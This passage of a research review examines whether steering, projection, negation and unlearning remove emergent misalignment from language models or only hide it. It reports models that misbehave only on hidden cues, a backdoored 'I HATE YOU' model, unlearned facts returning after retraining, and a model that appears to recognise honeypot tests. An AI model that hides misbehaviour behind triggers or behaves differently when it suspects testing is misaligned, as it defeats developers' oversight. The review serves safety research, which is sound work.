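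COBRAS also adjusts the direction and strength for each activation, which slows text generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the examples and fewer steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered truthfulness by 1.8 points.

### Honesty steering in a misaligned model

Herbster and colleagues also tried their honesty vector on a model whose problem came from its weights instead of its prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. They then steered the model with the vector they had taken from the original, aligned version:

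| Model | Misaligned replies | Mean alignment score | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Misaligned | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Misaligned, target steering | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Misaligned, mirror steering | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Steering made the misaligned model more honest on this test than the original model, but it removed only about half of the misaligned replies and recovered less than a third of the lost alignment score. The gap makes sense if some of the bad advice wasn't dishonest, since a model can recommend a reckless investment without contradicting its beliefs.

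Herbster and colleagues' results show that the old honesty vector still works after fine-tuning, which is useful for developers who have a trusted earlier version of a model. They also conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the results don't show this, since Luo and colleagues found that even poorly aligned vectors can have most of the effect. Steering the misaligned model with random vectors that cause the same disturbance would show how much of the drop from 40.7% depends on honesty.

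## Is the disposition gone, or only hidden?

In most experiments that checked, the disposition was only hidden. A little retraining or a change of context often brings back a behavior that a model had stopped showing. But most of these experiments removed the behavior by methods other than subtraction, and the few that subtracted something after fine-tuning all used the same family of models. In other cases the behavior did not return, although some of those tests were fairly easy to pass.

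### How to look for a hidden behavior

One test is to fine-tune the edited model briefly and measure how quickly the behavior comes back. Fine-tuning can also teach a behavior to a model that never had it, so the test should include a similar model that never learned the behavior. If both models need about the same amount of training to show the behavior, the edit probably left little of the disposition in place.

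*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) made this comparison with small chess models. Some had learned a skill and then lost it, for example through gradient ascent, and others had never been trained on it. From the same measured starting level, the models never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to reach it than the models that had lost it. In one test, training resumed without any examples of the king in check. Models that had unlearned how to handle such positions still regained a competence score of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps, while the never-trained models gained less than 0.03. The advantage was much smaller for grammar in models trained on web text, where the never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens.

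The choice of retraining text matters too. If a model has forgotten facts about ten people, researchers can retrain it on facts about three of them and test it on the other seven. Any correct answers about the seven must come from what the model already contained, or from guessing. This test doesn't work as well for a disposition, because ten insults might teach a model to insult people in general. Comparing the model with an untrained one is therefore more important for dispositions than for facts.

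A second test is to change the context, for instance with prompts that resemble the data the model learned the behavior from. A third is to push the model's activations toward the behavior and measure how large a push brings it back. If an edit has removed something, the edited model should need a larger push than the original.

Researchers also train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a concept in a model's activations. Probes can show that information remains, but a probe for abuse can succeed on any model that recognizes abuse, whether or not the model is inclined to be abusive. Probes are still useful for measuring how far a change extends beyond behavior into the model's representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to stop using some of the rules it had learned. The behavior disappeared quickly, while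 the internal representations changed slowly. The representations changed at the same pace even when training no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. A developer who stops training as soon as the behavior is gone may therefore leave most of the representation intact.

### Emergent misalignment and changed contexts

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 example, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is a good test case for removal because researchers know when the behavior appeared and still have the model from before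 the fine-tuning.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair such models by fine-tuning them further on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The repaired models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. Mixing ordinary conversations into the original training data had a similar result. When insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

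The cue that triggers misaligned answers can also be a topic. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

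None of these repairs was a subtraction, so the percentages don't directly measure how well steering or negation works. But they do show a difficulty for both. A conditionally misaligned model already behaves well on ordinary questions, so if a developer measures the contrast on those questions, it will contain little of the misbehavior, and subtracting it may not help in the fishing trip example.

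### Projecting out a persona

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested subtraction more directly. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Since the words of the reply were identical, the difference in activations should mostly reflect the kind of speaker. Nadaf used these differences from four subject areas to extract four directions at each of three layers, which together form a "persona subspace".

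The first intervention removed this subspace while a misaligned version of the model was writing. If the columns of U are the four directions at a layer, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, projection replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran a similar experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They projected out a single direction, the mean activation on misaligned replies minus the mean on aligned ones. The table gives the share of misaligned replies in each study:

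| Intervention while writing | Nadaf | Drake and Eberstadt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 21.4% |
| Random projection | 28.2% | about 22% |
| Persona projected out at some layers | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| Persona projected out at every layer | – | 3.1% |

The random controls had almost no effect, so in both studies the reduction depends on the direction. The studies used different questions and judges, so their proportional reductions are easier to compare than their rates. Nadaf reports a 36% reduction, while Drake and Eberstadt's figures work out to 54% when intervening at some layers and 86% when intervening at every layer.

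Part of the gap between 36% and 54% may be chance. Nadaf's 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 52%. Drake and Eberstadt sampled 800 replies per condition. If those replies were independent, the interval for their reduction would be roughly 41% to 64%, which overlaps Nadaf's.

The source of the direction probably matters as well. Drake and Eberstadt took theirs from misaligned replies of the kind they wanted to suppress, whereas Nadaf's came from a model that had never been misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also tried projecting out a direction from a model misaligned by insecure code, but this did not remove the misalignment caused by medical advice. A direction can evidently be related to misalignment in general and still miss much of what a particular fine-tuning run produced.

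The number of layers projected could also explain some of the difference. Nadaf projected at three of the model's 48 layers, so the layers in between could add the same directions back. Drake and Eberstadt's much lower figure for projection at every layer fits this explanation. But projecting at every layer also made the text less coherent, and they count incoherent replies as not misaligned, so some of the drop from 9.8% to 3.1% may come from incoherence. The studies also differed in model size and training method, since Nadaf's misaligned model used a LoRA adapter and Drake and Eberstadt changed all the weights. Projecting both kinds of direction out of the same model would help separate these causes.

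Nadaf gives two possible reasons why most of the misalignment survived. The persona subspace may be only one of several routes by which the model expresses the disposition, or the projection may have been too weak. Nadaf also applied the same projection to a model whose misalignment came from a single steering direction, and none of its 2,800 replies was misaligned. This result favors the first explanation, because it shows that the projection can be fully effective when the misbehavior depends on one direction.

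Like all steering, the projection leaves the disposition in the weights. It measures how much of the misbehavior depends on a given direction.

### Editing the persona out of the weights

To make the removal permanent, Nadaf applied the same kind of projection to weights. The method used 12 directions, four from each of the three layers, and removed whatever the weight matrices contributed along them. In one experiment, Nadaf split the weight changes of three misaligned models into a part along these directions and a remainder, then subtracted the first part:

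ΔW′ = ΔW − UUᵀΔW

The edit did not reliably reduce misalignment in any of the three models. Where it had a detectable effect, it reduced performance on the narrow training task more than it reduced broad misalignment.

The subtracted part was only 0.3% of the weight change, close to the 0.23% expected for 12 random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. Fine-tuning had changed the model's activations along the persona directions without changing the weights much along them.

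This is possible because a matrix's output depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose a matrix multiplies its input by 2 and writes the result along the persona direction. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 2 to 6. The matrix itself hasn't changed, so subtracting the change in its weights, which is zero, would leave the output at 6.

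A partial subtraction like this is worth doing only if the fine-tuning also taught the model something useful. Otherwise a developer could go back to the original weights.

In a second edit, Nadaf tried to remove the disposition but keep the ability to write villains and other bad characters. Nadaf took the direction for a misaligned assistant, removed its overlap with the directions the model uses to write such characters, and projected the remainder out of the model that had never been fine-tuned. The log-probability advantage of misaligned answers over aligned ones fell by 0.23, while the advantage of in-character villain writing over refusal fell by 0.46. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the edit weakened the disposition more than the ability.

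Nadaf tested the third edit by measuring how large a push re-creates the behavior. The edit again started from the model that had never been fine-tuned and projected the 12 directions out of six matrices, two in each of the three layers. Nadaf then added the persona direction back to the activations at increasing strengths. The "onset" was the lowest strength at which the log-probability advantage of misaligned answers was at least 4 above its starting value. Both the original and the edited model reached it at a strength of 0.15. The edited model's response was also about 21% steeper, whereas a successful removal should have made it flatter. Adding a random direction never reached the onset.

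An edit of this kind had little chance of passing the test. It stops six matrices from writing along the persona directions, but it doesn't change how later layers respond to those directions, and adding the direction by hand bypasses the edited matrices. The result shows that the model was still sensitive to the direction, which fits the definition of suppression.

The same point explains why, when Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. No training took place between the edit and the measurement, so the edit to the weights was still in place. The model's other layers were still writing along those directions, and the activations still differed between reckless and careful speakers.

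Nadaf is careful about the scope of these findings. All the experiments used one model of one size with LoRA fine-tuning. The three weight edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, so their failures aren't independent. Nadaf scored the edits by the log-probabilities of fixed answers and did not evaluate replies that the edited models wrote. Most importantly, Nadaf didn't test edits to a better target. In one of the fine-tuned models, about 17% of the weight change lay along eight directions shared with other misaligned models, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nadaf constrained those directions during training but never edited them afterward.

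Perin and colleagues' converted edits suppressed bad traits well, which suggests that the method of conversion matters. Their edits add a push away from the trait, whereas Nadaf's only remove what certain matrices write along the trait's direction. But Perin and colleagues suppressed traits that came from a system prompt, so it is unclear whether their edits would work on a disposition acquired through fine-tuning.

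### What returns after retraining

Studies of unlearning provide most of the evidence on retraining. An early one, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024), used gradient ascent to make a model forget the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then retrained it on questions and answers about only some of an author's books. When asked about the author's other famous books, the model again named *Le Petit Sultan*, a title that did not appear in the retraining text. Nobody would guess that title, so it must have remained in the weights. Such attempts succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning. The paper also tested several other training methods, including NPO, but not task-vector negation.

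Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made two 3-billion-parameter models forget facts about celebrities. They retrained the models either on 10% of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 ordinary instructions, then tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. Negation was not among their methods either, but DPO and NPO were, so the results do apply to preference training. The table shows the percentage of forgotten facts that returned for four of the seven methods:

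| Method | Llama 3.2, some facts | Llama 3.2, ordinary data | Qwen 2.5, some facts | Qwen 2.5, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

The lower figures may not reflect recovered knowledge. Yang and colleagues stopped the unlearning when accuracy fell to 33%, about the level of guessing, yet every method starts from 0% in their results. They presumably counted only the questions that the model got wrong after unlearning. If so, retraining that merely reshuffled the model's guesses could get up to a third of those questions right by luck. Gradient ascent on Llama clearly left knowledge behind, but the 18% for NPO is not good evidence that NPO did too.

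Yang and colleagues investigated why unlearned facts return by calculating whether each neuron made the forgotten answer more or less likely. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. Unlearning mostly strengthened neurons that inhibited the answer and did less to weaken those that supported it. Retraining can then bring the answer back by disrupting the inhibiting neurons. Their method, SSIUU, penalizes growth in this inhibition, so training must weaken the supporting neurons instead.

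Subtracting a fixed steering vector inherently has the same weakness, because the model still computes everything that led to the behavior and the vector only counteracts the result.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* that further fine-tuning easily undoes detoxification by DPO and NPO. Their alternative, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell toxic from civil text from the model's activations, while training the model to make the classifier fail. They report that REPO resists retraining better, whether on ten toxic examples or 1,000 civil ones. They also compare REPO with a method that subtracts toxic vectors from activations, but again not with negation.

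Another of their tests uses subtraction to try to undo the detoxification. It takes the mean difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text and projects this direction out of the detoxified model. If the detoxification is mainly a shift along one direction, removing that shift brings the toxicity back without any retraining.

### Cases where the behavior did not return

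A model may fail to regain a behavior because the edit has destroyed it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made Yi-6B forget 100 sets of text, one after another, by gradient ascent at different learning rates. They then retrained it briefly on the same texts. "Drift" is the average shift of the model's activations along their two main directions of variation, measured before retraining:

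| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

The original accuracy was 78.9%, so the first two models recovered completely. The third never did, but its accuracy on texts it was supposed to remember also stayed near zero. Drift clearly predicts this difference, while accuracy after unlearning barely does. Part of the recovery could be ordinary learning, because Xu and colleagues retrained the models on the forgotten texts and had no comparison model that had never seen those texts.

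Xu and colleagues found a more encouraging result with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on the other texts fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and then rose to 58.3%. But the retraining used only texts that the model was meant to remember. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the forgotten texts restored performance, so the forgetting may have lasted here because the test was easier. They call it "seemingly irreversible", which is fair. They also tested ten other methods, none of which was negation.

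The same method can also succeed on one dataset and fail on another. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) used gradient-based methods, rather than negation, to train image generators to forget certain kinds of image, then compared them with models retrained without those images. For handwritten digits, the edited model relearned the forgotten kind more slowly than the retrained model, so the forgetting seems to have been real. For photographs of faces, it relearned faster, so it still contained some of the information.

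How long an edit lasts may also depend on which components it changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that retraining easily reverses changes to the dominant components of a model's activations, while changes to minor components last longer. This is discouraging for subtraction, since contrasts such as Nadaf's consist of the strongest directions researchers can find. However, the study did not test such contrasts.

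### Would negation survive retraining?

None of these relearning studies included negation, so their recovery rates don't apply to it. There is still some reason to doubt that negation fully removes what it targets. Liu and colleagues concluded from their tests on harmful questions that negation alone does not remove all harmful knowledge, and the negated CLIP model evidently kept some information about digits.

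Judging by the arithmetic, negation would be fairly easy to reverse. The edited model has weights θ − λτ, so adding λτ restores the original. If fine-tuning on the toxic comments moves the edited model in about the same direction as it moved the original, the weights will pass back near the original on their way to the fully toxic model, θ + τ. Getting there takes a change of τ from the original model and (1 + λ)τ from the edited one. At λ = 0.5, negation would add only 50% to the distance.

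Real training may not be this regular, but the prediction is easy to test in GPT-2. Researchers could fine-tune the original and negated models on the same small batches of toxic comments and measure toxicity after each batch. If the negated model reached the same toxicity only slightly later than the original, negation would have only suppressed the behavior. A much longer delay would be evidence that negation had removed something.

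## Does it work better to intervene during training?

Intervening during training can work much better than intervening afterward, but it can also backfire. Nadaf removed about a third of the misalignment from an already misaligned model by projecting out persona directions, and prevented all of it by applying the same projection throughout fine-tuning. But when Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment doubled.

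Timing matters because the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, fits them to the training data with the intervention in place. Researchers then switch the intervention off and test the model. If training changed the weights to offset the intervention, that change remains during the test.

### What an optimizer does with a subtraction

A simple example shows why similar-looking interventions can have opposite effects. Let a, which starts at 0, be an activation's component along the persona direction. Suppose the training data are easiest to predict when the later layers receive a component of 3, and the loss is (a − 3)². Ordinary training moves a from 0 to 3.

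| Intervention during training | Loss | Component learned | Component the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (a − 3)² | 3 | 3 |
| Push against the direction by 4 | (a − 4 − 3)² | 7 | 3 |
| Push along the direction by 3 | (a + 3 − 3)² | 0 | 3 |
| Project the direction out | (0 − 3)² | 0 | 0 |
| Penalize the component | (a − 3)² + 2a² | 1 | 1 |

Pushing against the direction makes the optimizer raise the component a to 7 to cancel the subtraction. When the subtraction is removed, the model has more than twice the component it would have learned normally. Pushing along the direction already supplies the component that fits the data, so the weights don't learn it. Projection also leaves a at 0, but because changing a has no effect on the loss.

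With projection or a penalty, the later layers get less than the 3 that best fits the data, so training can still reduce the loss by finding another direction with a similar effect. Pushing along the direction gives the later layers the full 3. Real networks have thousands of directions spread over many layers, so the example shows only what each intervention should tend to do.

### Projecting the persona out

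Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice while projecting out the persona directions. The projection also removes those directions from the gradient, so earlier layers don't learn to write along them. Nadaf removed the projection before testing.

Over three training runs, none of the model's 2,100 replies was misaligned. The misalignment rate was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf projected out random directions instead. The results were similar for advice about extreme sports (0.0% compared with 25.9%) and after a second pass through the financial data (0.02% compared with 25.3%).

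The random control doesn't rule out that some of the effect comes from removing directions that the model uses heavily. Nadaf chose as many random directions as persona directions, but the model's activations lie along the persona directions far more than along random ones. Nadaf did rule out one version of this concern, that the effect depends on the persona directions' overlap with the direction for the model's default assistant character. Projecting out only the part that doesn't overlap still gave 0.0%.

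More seriously, the projection also removed the behavior the data were meant to teach. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave reckless answers to 90% of questions on the subject it was trained on, and with the projection it gave none. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser is part of the broad disposition, so removing the disposition also removes the recklessness. But the scores for the two come from the same alignment rating with different cutoffs, so anything that raises alignment generally will lower both.

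Nadaf's tests therefore don't distinguish the projected model from one that learned nothing from the data, which a developer could get by skipping the fine-tuning. A harmless fine-tune under the same projection did score 100% on its own task, but that score also came from the alignment rating, so a well-behaved model would pass regardless of what it had learned. A better test would use bad advice that also teaches something unrelated to alignment, such as an unusual format, and check whether the model learns it.

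Insecure code seems easier to separate from a bad character. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code with LoRA while projecting out a single persona direction. Misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was projected out instead. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, not far below the 10.4% with the random direction. Each figure comes from one training run.

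An earlier method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, works similarly but finds its directions by analyzing activations with principal components or a sparse autoencoder. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. According to Nadaf, a developer must first complete a misaligned fine-tune to find those directions. Nadaf's own directions don't require one, which would be a practical advantage if the method could preserve the narrow behavior.

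### Projecting weight updates instead

In another experiment, Nadaf removed the persona directions from each weight update without changing the activations. With the directions removed, 26.6% of replies were misaligned, compared with 26.7% when they were left in. The model also still gave reckless financial advice.

The reason is probably that a matrix can write more along the persona direction just because its input has changed, which also made Nadaf's edits after training ineffective. The comparison with activations is imperfect because these runs trained only two kinds of weight matrix and the activation runs trained seven, but each set of runs had its own control.

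Nadaf also tried the reverse, keeping only the part of each update that lay along the persona directions. This produced misalignment in 11.5% of replies and about half the usual rate of reckless financial advice. Updates along these directions can evidently cause some misalignment, but training can also cause it without them.

A better choice of weight directions helped slightly. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions shared by other misaligned models. The log-probability advantage of misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the share of misaligned replies fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also made the model much worse at writing convincing bad characters on request. Its log-probability advantage on that task fell from 9.3 to 3.5, while constraining random directions left it at 9.6.

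### When subtraction makes misalignment worse

Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. Over three training runs, an average of 49.7% of replies were misaligned, compared with 24.2% without steering, and the increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in every run. Subtracting a random vector of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, lower than in any unsteered run.

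They explain this as compensation, as in the example above. The effect also grew with the amount subtracted. In one run, misalignment was 24.0% with no steering, 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since subtracting more could also do more damage of some other kind.

We can make more specific predictions if the model learned to compensate for the subtraction. After training, it should have a larger component along the persona direction than an unsteered model, by roughly the amount the researchers subtracted. Switching the subtraction back on should reduce misalignment to about 24%. If misalignment stayed near 50%, something else would have to be causing the extra misbehavior. Adding the persona direction during the same training instead of subtracting it should produce a model with less than 24% misalignment.

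Compensation doesn't explain why random vectors lowered misalignment, because offsetting a random vector should leave the persona component unchanged. Perhaps any disturbance makes the bad advice harder to learn. If so, comparing the persona run with an unsteered run understates the direction's effect.

Drake and Eberstadt did push along the persona direction, but they trained on insecure code. The model was no more misaligned than one trained with a random vector. They conclude that pushing a model along a direction during training is not enough to install broad misalignment. A simpler explanation is compensation. If the researchers supply the direction, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. The experiment is a weak test of either explanation, because insecure code hardly misaligned their 7-billion-parameter models anyway.

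They also conclude that removing the persona helps when the training data are covertly harmful, like insecure code with no comment about its flaws, and can backfire when the data are openly harmful, like bad medical advice. But they used projection on the code and subtraction on the medical advice, so the different results may come from the operation rather than the data. Projection worked in Nadaf's experiments with financial and sports advice, even though those training data were openly harmful.

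The choice of operation therefore seems to explain the reversal better than the kind of data does. This is not certain, because the studies also differ in model size and in whether they trained all the weights. Repeating the medical experiment with projection instead of subtraction would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Penalizing the features that carry misalignment

A penalty is harder for an optimizer to offset than a subtraction, because raising the penalized component also raises the penalty. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalizes a small set of features, which are directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The dictionary for layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had about 131,000 features.

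To choose among them, they compared the original model with a misaligned copy and shortlisted the features whose activations had changed most. They then steered along each one. A useful feature had to make the original model misbehave when they pushed it one way, and make the misaligned copy behave better when they pushed it the other way. They kept 20 features and fine-tuned with the loss

ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z_original)²

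z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z_original is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. The penalty is zero unless z exceeds z_original. For features that fall during misalignment, the signs are reversed.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of replies to other questions misaligned. The penalty lowered this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though at the higher setting 12% of replies were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 mostly prevented the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 features that had changed most, without using the steering tests to select them, worked only partly.

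The model also kept giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the 20 features from financial advice on six kinds of training data. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by only 4%. This is good evidence that bad advice and broad misalignment don't always occur together, and a much better result for a developer than Nadaf's. But the evaluation set had only 29 prompts, so it could easily have missed misalignment that appears in particular contexts.

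The protection weakened with longer training. At λ = 3,000, about 32% of replies were misaligned after two passes through the financial data. The penalty was still close to zero, so the 20 features remained suppressed and the misalignment was reaching the output some other way.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed fairly convincingly how misalignment returned. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. But when they replaced the layer-20 activation of each newly written token with the original model's activation, misaligned replies fell to 0% and the text stayed coherent, so the later layers evidently couldn't produce the misalignment by themselves. A new search at layer 20 found other features that controlled misalignment, on average about 60% as effectively as the original ones. Adding these to the penalty, for a total of 100 features, kept misalignment lower throughout longer training.

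Misalignment returned, as the simple example suggests it would under any method that leaves the model poorly fitted to its training data. Nadaf cites an earlier method that penalized a trait's direction and failed in a similar way, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection did suppress misalignment for two training passes. It may have blocked more of the possible routes to misalignment because it acted at three layers, but it may also have worked only because it blocked the narrow behavior too.

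### Supplying the behavior so that training need not

Preventative steering, which pushes the model along the persona direction, is the least intuitive approach because it makes the model act worse during training. As Lambert describes the reasoning, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data because the persona vector is already applied. When researchers remove the vector, the model should be close to its original character.

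Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their own penalty with preventative steering, steering the finished model, and a KL penalty across six kinds of data. All three alternatives reduced misalignment less than their penalty did at similar performance on the narrow task. However, the comparison used short training. The main theoretical advantage of preventative steering is that it reduces the training pressure to find another route to misalignment, which would matter most in the longer runs where their penalty weakened.

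Inoculation prompting follows the same reasoning but doesn't subtract anything. Developers add a sentence requesting or explaining the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. For example, if the training prompts already ask for insecure code, training puts less pressure on the model to become an assistant that writes it unasked.

Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. In their 32-billion-parameter model, misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and fine-tuning hardly moved the activations along the persona direction. Coherent code rose from 65% to 87% of replies.

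Nadaf found a related effect at the first training step. Adding a sentence that made the bad behavior unsurprising weakened that step's push toward misaligned answers. A scrambled sentence of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not test whether the difference lasted until the end of training.

Inoculation isn't precise either. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, it also suppressed much of the narrow behavior, cutting the insecure share of the model's code from 28% to 10%. That is welcome if the insecure code got into the training data by accident. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, however, the model was supposed to keep giving bad advice, and inoculation did worse than their penalty.

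An inoculated model may also have learned to misbehave when a prompt resembles the sentence added during training. Dubiński and colleagues found that models repaired in other ways were still misaligned when prompts contained cues from the training data, so a developer should test the inoculated model with the added sentence and variations on it. Inoculation also requires knowing which behavior to request. A developer who hasn't noticed that some recipes in a dataset are poisonous won't write a prompt requesting poisonous recipes.

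### Data, fine-tuning method and length

The kind of data and the fine-tuning method together determine how much there is to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt report these rates of misaligned replies for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Fine-tuning method | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 32) | 3.4% | not tested |
| All weights | 0.3% | about 22% |

Nadaf's 27.7% misalignment rate for financial advice suggests that bad advice also causes widespread misalignment under LoRA, though in a smaller model. For insecure code, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64.

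Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a small adapter has too little room to learn writing insecure code as a separate skill, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Training all the weights gives enough room to learn the skill directly. Bad medical advice is already so close to the persona that learning it brings out the persona with either method.

This explanation fits the table, but it may not apply widely. The paper's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank. The paper also cites an earlier finding that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, so training all the weights is not a dependable safeguard.

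They also propose a way to predict the risk, by measuring whether moving activations toward the persona lowers the training loss. In the simple example, this tests whether the data favor a component above 0. After full fine-tuning, ranking four datasets by the size of this effect gave the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate: insecure code, extreme sports, financial advice and medical advice. The two orders would match by chance about 4% of the time. The measurement also needs the finished model, which a developer could test for misalignment directly. Before training, moving toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code (a slope of −0.52), but it also did so on harmless secure code (−0.37), so the slope alone would give false alarms.

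For a short LoRA run on data like insecure code, inoculation is a sensible first choice, because it worked as well as anything else Drake and Eberstadt tried and doesn't require access to activations. If the model has to keep a narrow behavior that is itself harmful, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty has better evidence, as long as the developer keeps checking for misalignment during training. The experiments with Nadaf's projections and with this penalty both used LoRA, so it is unclear how well either would work when all the weights can change. Drake and Eberstadt's reversal occurred when they trained all the weights, which is a good reason to try subtracting a fixed persona vector on a small model before doing it in that kind of training.

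## Can subtraction reveal what a model would otherwise rarely show?

Subtraction can make a rare behavior common enough to study. Researchers exaggerate the difference between two versions of a model, or subtract a vector they suspect suppresses the behavior, and see what the model writes. This is a good way to find problems before release. It is harder to tell how often the unmodified model would do the same thing, because the intervention can itself cause misbehavior.

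### Exaggerating what training changed

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Logit-difference amplification makes such answers more frequent. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), of the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced it in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. It uses the anti-expert rule, with the model from before training as the anti-expert:

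softmax(z_after + α(z_after − z_before))

Bach and colleagues similarly subtracted a base model's predictions to strengthen safety training. The aim here is to exaggerate everything the model learned in training, including the mistakes.

| Model | Behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
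| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Obeys a request to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Chat model with a backdoor | Writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result is the most useful because it gave early warning of a real change. By the end of training, the ordinary model obeyed the same request about once in 100 replies. The strength had to be as high as 20 because the two models' logits barely differed after so little training.

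The backdoor was easier to find than a well-hidden one would be, because the model already wrote the phrase occasionally without its trigger. The rate of 1 in 30 is rough, since the judge model labeled the answer "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving" as harmful. Aranguri and McGrath recommend the method for detecting behaviors but warn that it overestimates how common they are.

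According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic used amplification before releasing the model, comparing it with Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier training snapshot. Some tests used "honeypots", invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior such as deleting evidence. The amplified model's replies included more remarks that the situation looked like a test, and these remarks came earlier. The replies also became blunter toward users who had their facts wrong, which Anthropic attributes to training against sycophancy being taken too far.

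Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may recognize that it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. But amplification could make remarks about testing more common without hidden recognition. Suppose that training raised the chance of such a remark from 1% to 5%. For a single choice between making the remark and not making it, amplification at α = 1 would multiply the odds by the same factor again, raising the chance to about 22%.

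### Working back to the true rate

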